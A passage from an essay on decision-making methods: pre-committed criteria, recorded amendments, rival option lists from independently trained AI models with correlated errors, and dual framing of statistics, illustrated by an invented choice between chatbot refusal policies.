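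A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the rubric's effect from that of everything else that changed, so more data of the same kind would not settle the matter. Women earned 15.8% of American engineering doctorates in 2000 and 24% in 2019, so later searches could draw on more female candidates. Near the start of the first period, the university had introduced equity advisers, diversity statements and training for search committees, which might have taken years to have an effect. The rubric was also introduced with a new kind of meeting, in which a colleague began by presenting everyone's scores and comments anonymously so that the first speaker could not set the tone. And the recruitment committee had chosen the 62 semifinalists, 32 of them women, before anybody filled in the form, so a change in who reached that list could have raised the number of women hired even if the rubric had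 no effect. Blair-Loy and colleagues say that they cannot fully attribute the increase to the rubric. To isolate its effect, researchers would need to compare departments that adopted a rubric with similar departments that did not over the same years, preferably deciding at random which departments adopt one.

The scores are more informative than the hires. For research productivity, women scored 0.36 points lower on average than men with the same seniority and number of published articles. The gap was 0.29 points when the researchers used the H-index, which combines how much a scientist publishes with how often others cite that work. There were only 62 candidates and the researchers could control for only a few things, so part of the gap may reflect qualities of the work that neither measure captures. But the written comments were also more favorable to men. Half of the women received at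 least one negative comment on their publications, compared with a quarter of the men. Words such as "outstanding" appeared in the comments on 32% of men and 9% of women.

A likely explanation is that the department had fixed the headings but not what counted as excellent under each. Evaluators can then redefine "productive" to suit a candidate, as they might otherwise have redefined "qualified". The rating scale can also matter. Culpepper, White-Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Do Rubrics Live up to Their Promise?*, cite a study of teaching evaluations at one university in which men and women received more similar ratings on a six-point scale than on a ten-point one, perhaps because a perfect ten brings to mind stereotypes of brilliance.

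Culpepper and colleagues also observed five search committees. Rubrics helped the committees state their criteria clearly and apply them to the evidence, but some committees wrote or used them in ways that seemed to preserve bias. All five committees used rubrics, so the study can't measure the overall effect. It suggests that a form with vague headings offers little protection against bias. Blair-Loy and colleagues recommend including at least one heading that the committee can check against an independent figure. If the scores and the figures disagree for one group of candidates, the committee's other scores may be inaccurate too.

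### Judging each criterion before judging the whole

Even precise criteria can fail if an early overall impression influences each score. A reader who already likes policy A may rate its wrongful refusals as less serious than the same number under another policy. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) describes a procedure designed to counter this, called the mediating assessments protocol. The decision-makers first agree on a short list of separate assessments, such as the quality of a company's management and the likely cost of merging with it. They then make each assessment on its own evidence, as independently of the others as possible. They discuss the decision as a whole only after they have finished all the assessments.

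The last stage allows for intuition, so the protocol is more than a formula that adds up scores. Kahneman had tried the idea in the 1950s, when he redesigned the interviews that the Israeli army used to assign recruits. Interviewers scored six traits one at a time, then closed their eyes and gave an overall judgment. That judgment predicted performance about as well as the sum of the six scores, and both did much better than the old free-form interviews. Intuition seems to be more useful when people have first assessed each part carefully.

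Most of the evidence for the protocol comes from interviews like these, where judgments can be checked against a recruit's later performance. The choice between policies A and B can't be checked this way. The reason to use the protocol there is that it limits how many judgments one striking sentence can affect. One colleague could assess how much damage the missed harmful requests would do, and another could assess how much the wrongful refusals would hurt the people refused, before either knows which policy does better on the other's measure. An opening paragraph about a misuse scandal would then affect at most one of the two assessments. The colleagues would still have to combine their findings, and separating the assessments doesn't help them decide how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one missed harmful request.

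### Criteria written in advance are incomplete

The main objection to pre-commitment is that people don't know everything they care about until they see what is on offer. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked people to list their objectives for a decision that mattered to them, then showed them a longer master list and asked which items were relevant. People had left out nearly half of the objectives that they then recognised as their own, and they rated the missing objectives as almost as important as those they had listed. The pattern was the same among decision-makers at a technology firm. A lead who writes down criteria in ten minutes and refuses to revisit them may therefore leave out half of what they value.

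Criteria can also change as people judge. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners grade the outputs of language models with a tool that helped them turn their criteria into automatic checks. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also led them to revise those criteria. They added new ones when they met unforeseen kinds of failure, and reinterpreted existing ones. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and argue that people can't fully settle such criteria before seeing outputs. Nine people are too few to show how common the drift is.

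From the outside, this kind of drift looks the same as the problem that pre-commitment is meant to prevent. A practitioner who learns from an unexpected output and a manager who redefines a job to suit a favourite candidate both change their criteria after seeing the options. Forbidding all changes would stop the manager, but it would also make the practitioner ignore what they learned from the outputs.

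A better rule is to allow amendments and keep a record of them. Whoever changes the criteria must date the change, write down the reason, and rescore every option under the new version. The date shows that the new criterion came after the options. The written reason lets a colleague ask whether the decision-maker would have accepted it if it had favoured a different option. Rescoring every option prevents the decision-maker from applying a new standard to only one of them. The rule can't stop someone from amending the criteria until their favourite wins, but anyone who reads the record will be able to see that the amendments all helped the same option.

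Scientists already work in roughly this way. Tierney and colleagues preregistered their analysis of the police chief experiment and published a list of their departures from it. They also planned to split their data randomly into two parts, explore one freely, register any promising analysis they found, and test it on the other. The research lead could adapt this to criteria drift by reading a random sample of the refused requests without knowing which policy had refused them, revising the criteria in light of that sample, and fixing them before seeing how the policies scored on the rest. The lead would then do most of the learning before being able to know which policy it helped.

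### The exchange rate, written down first

In the invented refusal-target example, the criterion to write down is the lead's exchange rate between wrongful refusals and harmful requests. Calling that rate r puts both kinds of failure on one scale, so that each policy has a total cost, counted in wrongful refusals:

- policy A costs 3r + 600, for 3 harmful requests let through and 600 legitimate ones refused;
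- policy B costs 6r + 150, for 6 harmful requests let through and 150 legitimate ones refused.

Policy A is cheaper when 3r + 600 is less than 6r + 150, which happens when r is above 150, the same break-even rate as before. Suppose the lead wrote down a rate of 200 before reading about the two policies. Policy A then costs 1,200 and policy B costs 1,350, so the lead chooses A.

The summary's wording doesn't affect this calculation. Whether it counts the harmful requests stopped or those let through, the policies differ by three requests. At 200 wrongful refusals per harmful request, that difference is worth 600 wrongful refusals, more than the 450 extra refusals that policy A causes.

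The lead has to write the number down before learning the break-even rate. Someone who picks 200 already knowing that 150 separates the policies is just choosing policy A and expressing that choice as a number. The lead should also state the number in requests instead of percentages. If real traffic had ten times as many legitimate requests as the test, the break-even rate would be 1,500, and a lead who had written down 200 would correctly switch to policy B. A lead whose only criterion was "refuse no more than 7% of legitimate requests" would accept policy A in both cases.

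Few people could name a single rate with confidence, but a range is often enough. If the lead writes "between 160 and 300", every value in it favours policy A. If the range includes 150, the lead knows that the wording could change the decision, and can ask a colleague for a judgment or look for a third policy.

Wording can also influence the rate the lead chooses. "How many nurses would you turn away to stop one fraudster?" will probably produce a lower number than "How many people would you ask to rephrase a question in order to prevent one attack?" Pre-commitment therefore moves the framing problem to an earlier question. That is still an improvement if whoever words that question doesn't know which answer will favour which policy.

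An amendment can be worked through in the same way. Suppose, still in the invented example, that the lead reads some of the refused requests and finds that many come from health workers asking about drug doses. Policy A wrongly refuses 150 of them and policy B refuses 30, and these are already part of the 600 and the 150. The lead decides that refusing a health worker is worse than refusing somebody who wants help with a crime novel, and records the change. The result depends on how much worse:

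| Weight of refusing a health worker | Policy A's refusals, weighted | Policy B's refusals, weighted | Break-even rate | Choice at a rate of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original criteria) | 600 | 150 | 150 | A |
| 2 | 750 | 180 | 190 | A |
| 3 | 900 | 210 | 230 | B |

The new criterion is sensible, and Bond, Carlson and Keeney's results suggest that a lead working alone might well have missed it. But a lead who already preferred policy B could get that result just by choosing a weight of 3. A colleague couldn't prove from the record whether that happened, but could see that the decision now depends on whether the weight is 2 or 3, which is much better to argue about than whether policy B "feels more balanced". The lead could also ask somebody who hasn't seen the table to set the weight.

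### When the AI system writes the criteria or supplies the figures

All of this assumes that the lead sets the criteria. If an AI system drafts them, it can settle the choice before any options appear. In the invented example, the system might propose this rule: "Choose the policy that stops the most harmful requests, provided it answers at least 90% of legitimate ones." Policy A would win, because it answers 94%. If the rule were instead "Choose the policy that wrongly refuses the fewest legitimate requests, provided it stops at least 90% of harmful ones," the winner would be Policy B, which stops 94%. Both rules sound responsible, and a busy lead might sign either, then apply it faithfully and with more confidence than a bare recommendation would have deserved.

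The rubric that the engineering department adapted from another university's published template shows how much the choice of headings can matter. Women scored lower than men on research productivity and impact, higher on contributions to diversity, and about the same on overall impression. Blair-Loy and colleagues think the higher scores under one heading may have offset the lower ones under the others. If so, a form without the diversity heading would have ranked some candidates differently, even if everyone filled it in honestly. Whoever drafts the form makes a value judgment by including or omitting that heading.

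People remember only about half of their own objectives unaided, so refusing all help with the criteria would also be a mistake. The lead can first write and date a list alone, and only then ask the AI system what the list might be missing. The lead records any suggestion they adopt as an amendment, with a reason. The system's choice of suggestions can still steer the lead, but readers can compare the final criteria with the original list and see which came from whom.

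Pre-commitment offers even less protection against bad figures. The lead's rate of 200 is useful only if the counts it multiplies are right, and in the invented example the AI system produced those counts. Suppose that one of the three extra "harmful" requests that policy A stops was a legitimate question from a security researcher. Policy A then stops only two more harmful requests than policy B and wrongly refuses 451 more legitimate ones. The break-even rate rises to 225.5, so the lead who wrote down 200 should choose policy B. One wrong label has reversed the decision, although the lead's values and the wording of the summary are unchanged. To catch the error, somebody other than the system would have to check the labels, starting with the few requests that the two policies treat differently. Even with accurate figures, criteria that the lead wrote alone can only rank the policies that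 the system listed.

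## Getting rival option sets from independently trained models

Suppose that the AI system in the invented refusal-target example left out a third policy. Under policy C, the chatbot asks the user a question before refusing a doubtful request. It would stop 96 of the 100 harmful requests and wrongly refuse 250 of the 10,000 legitimate ones. At the exchange rate of 200 that the lead wrote down in advance, the three policies compare as follows:

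| | Harmful requests let through | Legitimate requests wrongly refused | Total cost at a rate of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 3 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Policy B | 6 | 150 | 1,350 |
| Policy C | 4 | 250 | 1,050 |

The lead chose A from a list of two policies, but would have chosen C if it had been listed. Policy C is the best of the three at every exchange rate between 50 and 350, so a lead at 100 and a lead at 200 would both have picked it, even though they disagree about A and B. Because C was left out, the lead chose a worse policy, and the decision looked like a harder conflict of values than it was.

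Nothing on the list shows that policy C is missing, so reading it more carefully would not have helped. The remedy is to ask a second, independently trained model for its own list. That model would supply the idea of policy C, which is to ask before refusing, but someone would still have to test the policy to learn that it stops 96 harmful requests and wrongly refuses 250 legitimate ones.

### When two models miss the same option

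How much a second list helps depends on whether the second model tends to think of what the first one missed. Suppose that each model misses an important option 30% of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If the misses are correlated, the chance that both miss it is:

q² + ρq(1 − q)

Here q is each model's chance of missing the option, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the models always miss together. With a correlation of 0.6, the chance that both miss the option is 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21, or about 22%. The second list therefore lowers the risk from 30% to 22%, while a list from an independent model would lower it to 9%. When the first model has missed the option, an independent second model supplies it 70% of the time and the correlated one 28% of the time.

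Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voting mechanism takes the majority's output as correct. The method relies on independently written programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested this with 27 versions of one program. The versions were individually very reliable, but several failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson concluded that any estimate of such a system's reliability must allow for dependent errors.

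A likely reason is that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody. If so, even two AI models that shared no training data would sometimes overlook the same unusual policy.

### How alike the models' mistakes are

Nobody appears to have measured the correlation between models' omissions from lists of options. Most of the research concerns wrong answers to questions that have a right answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. These percentages can't go straight into the formula because they measure how often two models agree when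 both are wrong, not how often both are wrong.

A third dataset comes closer. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers compared their ratings with a human's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the human's ratings correlated at about 0.65. This may be an overestimate, because any quirk in the human's ratings would make both models appear to err in the same direction.

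Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the models' agreement about them may have been correct. But an applicant whom no firm shortlists is in much the same position as policy C.

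The correlation may be higher among better models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity that allows for chance agreement. The simpler measure on which they based it is:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two models count as agreeing on a question when both get it right or both get it wrong. If each is right 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they agree on 91%, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. For two equally accurate models, this score equals ρ in the formula for missed options. The full measure also distinguishes between different wrong answers and uses the probability each model assigns to each answer.

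Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same tendency, even among models from different companies with different architectures. The models in both studies are now old, and the trend may not have continued. But it counts against this remedy, since a lead will usually want the most capable models to draw up the lists.

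Two studies also found high correlations between different models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found that the errors in single estimates from different models correlated at 0.59.

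*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' answers deviated on 62 tasks. Most of the models correlated at about 0.90, but Claude and Gemini correlated with each other at only 0.12. In the forecasting study, models from the same two companies had correlated at 0.74. The correlation between two vendors' models evidently changes with the task, and probably with the model version, so a lead can't look up a fixed figure. The 0.6 in the worked example is plausible for factual questions but could be well off for lists of policies.

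Models may differ more on questions of value. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites a study by Sachdeva and van Nuenen that found low agreement between models on everyday moral dilemmas. This is encouraging, but two models can disagree about which option is best and still propose the same options.

### How alike their suggestions are

Research on open-ended requests is closer to the task of listing options. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests that have many good answers, such as writing a metaphor about time. They turned the answers into numerical representations of meaning and measured their similarity, where 1 means identical. The similarity between different models' answers to the same request averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. For answers drawn at random from the whole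 pool, similarity was only 0.1 to 0.2.

The comparison with random answers exaggerates the effect, because any two answers to one request share a topic and a format (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*). In Jiang and colleagues' data, answers to the same request that expressed different ideas had a typical similarity of about 0.7. Ordinary pairs of answers to one request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs that expressed different ideas, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Neither team had human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be repeating a human habit.

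Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the answers used a river. The more useful finding for a decision-maker is that 26 of the 37 different comparisons appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. If the same is true of policies, a lead who asks a model for its best policy will probably get the most common one, and a lead who asks for ten has a better chance of seeing policy C. However, most of the answers with several metaphors came from only five of the models. Other changes to the request, such as telling the model to avoid what most models would write, made the answers measurably more varied but didn't clearly increase the number of distinct ideas.

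The most direct test of pooling lists comes from business research. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, asked models for new products that would sell to college students for under $50. They scored each set of 100 ideas for diversity, defined as 1 minus the average similarity between ideas:

| Source of the 100 ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
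| Students | 0.773 |
| Four vendors' models, 25 ideas each | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the most diverse single model | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o with randomly assigned personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o with a plain request | 0.679 |
| o3-mini, the least diverse single model | 0.495 |
| GPT-4o in 100 separate sessions, one idea each | 0.452 |

The pool of four models did about as well as the students and only slightly better than the best single model, a difference within the margin of error. Its main advantage is protecting a lead who might otherwise pick a narrow model, such as o3-mini, which kept proposing desk organisers. Telling a single model to answer as a series of different people, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, worked about as well as using models from four vendors and would be much easier to arrange.

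Asking the same model again in a fresh session is no substitute for asking an independently trained one. Separate sessions gave the least varied ideas of all. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests this is because a model merges everything it has learned into one body of knowledge and draws on all of it every time, whereas each person knows a different part of the world.

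These results concern average variety, and a varied list can still lack the one option that matters. Terwiesch and colleagues also checked how close GPT-4o came to each of 200 human ideas as its list grew from 100 ideas to 1,000. The average distance to the nearest AI idea fell steadily, from 0.546 to 0.478, but the distance for the hardest human idea to match fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. Some human ideas seem hard for a model to reach just by producing more ideas.

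### Why separately built models converge

Kim and colleagues found that models make more similar errors when they come from the same company, share a base architecture or are of similar size. A lead could avoid such pairs if these relationships were public, but often they are not. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

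Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may give similar answers because they share data sources or are trained on text generated by other models, but vendors don't publish enough about their training to settle the matter. Training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model is called distillation. It is cheaper than paying people to write examples, but it passes on habits as well as skills. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reviews research which found that when the teacher's outputs lack variety, the student's vary even less. Two companies that distil from the same teacher could therefore sell models with the same blind spots under different names.

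Later stages of training may also affect how similar models' mistakes are. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes, and that this trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Their preliminary analysis also suggested that a different architecture might not be enough to make a model err differently.

Having different vendors is weak evidence that two models are independent. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the researchers expected a checking model from another family to share fewer errors with the original judge, but it did not. A Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes did.

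A better approach is to test the models on past decisions. The lead's team could collect 50 good options from decisions it already understands well, ask each model to list options for those decisions, and count how many of the 50 are missing from each list and from both. If two models each miss 15, they would share four or five misses if their misses were independent, and about eleven if the correlation were 0.6. The result would be rough, and the models' training data might include accounts of well-known decisions. But the test would measure how often the models miss the same good options, which the published studies do not.

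### What a vendor's training rules out

Models can also agree because their vendors trained them towards similar values. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) argues that this training limits which recommendations a model can produce, however an organisation words its requests. A model's baseline is how often it recommends each option when the request is neutral. The behavioural feasible set contains every mix of recommendations within a certain distance of that baseline, and the vendor's training determines how large the distance is. Park measures this distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

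If a model recommends an option with probability p at baseline, bringing it to an even split requires a distance of at least ½ ln[1 ÷ 4p(1 − p)]. This minimum is 0.51 for a baseline of 90% and 1.61 for 99%, so strong preferences are much harder to shift. Nobody outside the vendor can observe the limit, so Park tested whether a change of circumstances could reverse a model's recommendation.

The test used 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor the levels or halt production to find the source. One option in each dilemma fitted the values that vendors say they train for, such as safety, honesty and privacy. Park put each dilemma to the models under four conditions: neutrally, with an emphasis on shareholder returns, in a financial crisis, and under pressure from competitors. Each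 model answered 50 times per condition. One of them, Meta's small Llama model, took part in two versions, from before and after the training that instils such values:

| | Llama before | Llama after | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas in which the model favoured the vendor's values when asked neutrally | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Cases in which pressure reversed that preference | 20 of 30 | 5 of 57 | 15 of 60 | 1 of 60 |

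The comparison between the two Llamas is the cleanest because only the later training differs, but it probably overstates how much flexibility that training removed. The Llama without the later training chose each option about half the time overall, and even where it favoured the vendor's values, it did so only 58% of the time on average. A model whose choices are split almost evenly is easy to tip past 50%, which doesn't obviously make it a better adviser. Even when shareholders complain, many people would also want a model to keep recommending that the factory halt production.

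A rival model can add little where vendors share a value. When Park asked neutrally, GPT and Claude favoured the same option in all 20 dilemmas. They diverged mainly under pressure, most clearly where third parties' welfare was at stake, where GPT reversed in 7 of 9 cases and Claude in 1 of 9. A lead who consulted both could easily mistake agreement that comes from a shared training aim for two independent judgments.

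Training can also change whose interests a model puts first. In a second study, Park had the two Llamas rank five groups in eight business decisions. The untrained version put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers 8% of the time. After training, the figures were 28% and 42%. Park didn't ask any model to list options, so it is only a guess that such priorities also affect which options a model leaves out. If they do, two models with cautious training might both fail to list a policy that refuses almost nothing in the refusal-target example.

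### What people do with rival proposals

No study appears to have tested the whole remedy on a normative decision by giving people option sets from independently trained models and measuring what they then chose. The oldest related research comes from management. In what researchers called the expert approach, executives base decisions on analyses and proposals prepared by their staff. Two techniques add conflict to this process. In devil's advocacy, somebody criticises the proposal. In dialectical inquiry, somebody also draws up a rival plan based on opposing assumptions, and the group debates the two plans. Cosier identified the rival plan as the fundamental difference between the techniques and asked whether it is needed.

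Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both seem to be better than seeking consensus. In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) found that groups using either technique produced better recommendations than their average member did alone, while groups that sought consensus did not. In *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk report that earlier research found both techniques better than the expert approach.

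The evidence is less clear on whether the rival plan adds anything to the criticism. Schwenk's meta-analysis of laboratory experiments (1990) found that devil's advocacy had an advantage over the expert approach, but it found no reliable advantage for dialectical inquiry. But in *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), where business students and experienced managers played a management game, dialectical inquiry left their companies in a better long-term position than devil's advocacy did. Participants were also more satisfied with it. All of these experiments needed a standard for judging strategies, such as a score in the game, and normative decisions have no such standard.

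It may also matter whether the dissenter is sincere. In experiments published in 2001, Nemeth and colleagues found that groups produced more and better solutions when one person sincerely held a minority view than when the researchers had told that person to play devil's advocate. An AI system that the lead instructs to attack policy A resembles the devil's advocate. A second model that drew up a different list without access to the first was at least not told to disagree, though nobody knows whether people respond to it as they would to a sincere colleague.

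More recent experiments have people judge debates between AI systems. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had 68 people judge factual claims about COVID-19. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time. The share of correct judgments rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with the debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser. In the 140 sessions where the judge began with the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge ended with the right answer only 49% of the time.

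*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with less familiar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but a single adviser did not raise it. The debate group started with lower accuracy, so it had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues describe the results of earlier experiments as mixed. In one, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

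These debates provide limited evidence about rival option sets, for two reasons. Both debaters were copies of one model, so the benefit came from giving them opposite positions, not from independent training. Each debater also defended an answer the researchers supplied. Two systems debating policy A against policy B might expose every weakness in both policies, but neither system would have a reason to bring up policy C.

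People also tend to read too much into agreement between AI systems. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people predicted things like a stranger's income, first on their own and then with advice from AI systems that were each right 70% of the time. In the income task, people who started with the right answer kept it 60% of the time when two of three advisers agreed on a wrong answer, but only 21% of the time when all three did. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. If two models agree because they share training data, a lead who treats the agreement as confirmation could end up worse off than with one model.

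In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an interface showed people the separate pieces of advice behind an AI system's recommendation. People followed the advice more when the pieces agreed, but seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions, perhaps because the interface didn't explain what the disagreement meant. A rival list has an advantage here, because an option that appears on only one list gives the lead something concrete to examine.

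### How many models, who merges the lists, and who goes first

The gain from each further model shrinks quickly when their misses are correlated. The table shows the chance that every model misses an option that each misses 30% of the time. The last column assumes that the models share a blind spot, so that for 60% of options they all succeed or all fail together:

| Number of models | Independent misses | Correlation of 0.6 |
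|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 22% |
| 3 | 3% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 18% |

Under this assumption, adding more models cannot bring the risk below 18%. If some options are merely harder to think of than others, five models would miss 14%, but the second model would still bring the largest gain. Tsuchiya and Baba also found that three advisers made people more accurate than one did in two of the three tasks, and that five brought no further improvement. Two or three models are probably enough, especially if a lead uses the time saved to make them differ, by giving them different personas or asking for a long list.

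Merging the lists by vote would undo the benefit, since it would remove the options that only one model thought of. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which 15 models answered legal questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Some of those right answers must have been lucky guesses, which are less likely in an open list, but the merged list should still contain every option that any model proposed.

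If another AI system merges the option sets, the original problem returns, because that system decides what the lead sees. It may also favor options from models similar to itself. When Goel and colleagues had nine models score other models' answers, each gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

The lead or a colleague can do most of the merging by combining duplicates and removing an option only if another is at least as good on every criterion the lead has written down and better on at least one. This would remove the invented decoy that is worse than policy A on both criteria, but keep A, B and C. Neither rule requires an exchange rate. A long list is also less of a burden for a lead who fixed a rate in advance, since they can use it to rank thirty tested policies as easily as three. The merged list should not show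 how many models proposed each option, because the lead may mistake a common suggestion for a good one.

The models should work without seeing one another's lists. When Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o make existing product ideas bolder, the ideas grew more alike, and many ended up involving scents. The lead should also write the brief. If the first model writes it for the second, a brief about "choosing between strict and lenient refusal" could steer both away from a policy of asking first.

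People should make their own list before reading the others. They will probably miss more than a model does, but they may miss different things. Suppose the lead overlooks an important option half the time, and these misses correlate with the first model's at only 0.1. The chance that both miss it is then about 17%, compared with 22% for the first model paired with a second model that misses less often but whose misses correlate more with the first's. The 0.1 is an assumption based on how weakly human forecasters' errors correlate with one another. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between people and models. A colleague who has had to deal with wrongly refused users might well have thought of asking users a question first.

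## Describing each option in more than one frame

The research lead in the invented refusal-target example now has three policies to compare, and each needs a description. "Policy C stops 96 harmful requests in 100" and "policy C lets through 4 harmful requests in 100" are both accurate, but they may leave the lead with different impressions. The simplest remedy is dual framing, giving the reader both versions before they choose. A doctor might say that five years after surgery, 90% of patients are alive and 10% are dead. Gigerenzer (2014) recommends that wording in reply to people who think framing is unavoidable because every expert has to pick a frame. He adds that framing effects tend to disappear when people get the full information.

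One reason to expect this is that a single count can be ambiguous. Saving 200 of 600 people is the same as losing 400 only if both numbers are exact. In an experiment with 147 people, the psychologist David Mandel found evidence that readers take such numbers as minimums. If at least 200 people will live, more may survive, and if at least 400 will die, more may die. Someone who reads the numbers this way can prefer the sure programme when it is described by lives saved and the gamble when it is described by deaths, without contradiction. Giving both counts rules out these readings, because 200 and 400 add up to 600.

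The experimental results on dual framing are more mixed than in Gigerenzer's summary. Dual framing usually shrinks the difference in responses between frames, but the responses of people who read both versions do not reliably fall halfway between those of people who read only one or the other.

### An experiment in which the gap mostly closed

The strongest support for dual framing comes from an experiment with 580 participants that Druckman published in 2004. It used four framing problems, including the disease problem. Participants in the control condition read one frame and chose alone. Those in the counter-framing condition read one frame and then the opposite one before choosing. The rest discussed the problems in groups, some made up of people who had all read the same frame and others of people who had read different ones.

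Without a remedy, the predicted chance that a person would mostly choose the options that the negative frame favours was 47% after the negative frame and 12% after the positive one, a gap of 35 percentage points. Counter-framing cut the gap by 80%, to 7 points. This remaining gap, between people who read the two frames in opposite orders, was not statistically significant. Discussion also weakened the framing effect in groups whose members had read different frames, but it helped less when everyone had read the same one.

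A gap may have remained even though the 7-point difference was not statistically significant. If the 580 participants were spread evenly over the four conditions and two frames, each group had about 72 people, and the difference had a margin of error of roughly 15 points. The true gap could have been zero or as large as 20 points. Detecting a 7-point gap reliably would take more people in each group than took part in the whole experiment. A reduction from 35 points to 20 would still be worthwhile, but the 80% figure is imprecise.

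Counter-framing also moved choices overall towards the options that the negative frame favours. This suggests that the two frames had unequal influence on people who read both, though the shift is not necessarily a distortion.

### When two frames do not meet in the middle

Medical researchers have compared dual framing with single frames more often than anyone else, because surgeons can describe the same operation by how many patients survive or by how many die. According to the review *Describing treatment effects to patients*, people were about one and a half times as likely to prefer surgery to other treatments when they read survival figures as when they read mortality figures. The effect was less convincing in the better studies and in studies of actual decisions.

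Armstrong, Schwartz and colleagues (2002), in *Effect of Framing as Gain versus Loss on Understanding*, gave questionnaires to 451 people waiting for jury duty in Philadelphia. Participants saw survival curves (how many patients were still alive over time), mortality curves (how many had died), or both, and decided whether they would have preventive surgery. Those who saw only the mortality curves were less likely to want surgery than either other group. People who saw both therefore chose much as if they had seen only the survival curves.

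Peng, He and colleagues (2013), in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, found something similar among 404 first-year medical students in China. The students chose between surgery, which half of patients survive and 40 in 100 outlive by five years, and radiation, which everyone survives but after which only 20 in 100 are alive five years later. They answered on a scale from 1, for confidently choosing radiation, to 6, for confidently choosing surgery. Half of them imagined that they were the patient, and half imagined that they were advising one. Their average answers were as follows:

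| | Survival figures only | Mortality figures only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising a patient | 3.41 | 2.16 | 3.03 |
| Choosing for oneself | 2.64 | 2.28 | 2.56 |

Peng and colleagues report no significant difference between the students who read both figures and those who read only survival figures. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each group had only 63 to 75 students. Among the advisers, the average for those who read both figures, 3.03, is also not reliably different from 2.79, the halfway point between the two single frames. Some of the published significance tests also contradict one another, so the averages are a safer guide than the test results.

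The framing effect was clear only among the students who gave advice. If this holds more widely, framing is more likely to affect the research lead, who is choosing for users and possible victims rather than for themselves. But the comparison used only one scenario and students who had barely begun their training.

A larger study came to the opposite result about which frame prevails. Researchers in Geneva surveyed 1,431 doctors and 1,121 patients who had recently left hospital. Each person read about a hypothetical trial in which a new drug saved more lives than the old one but caused more side effects. The wording of the results varied at random, and some people received all three versions together. These are the shares who rated the new drug as better:

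| How the results were worded | Doctors | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| 96% survive, against 94% | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| 4% die, against 6% | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| Deaths fall by a third | 93.8% | 89.3% |
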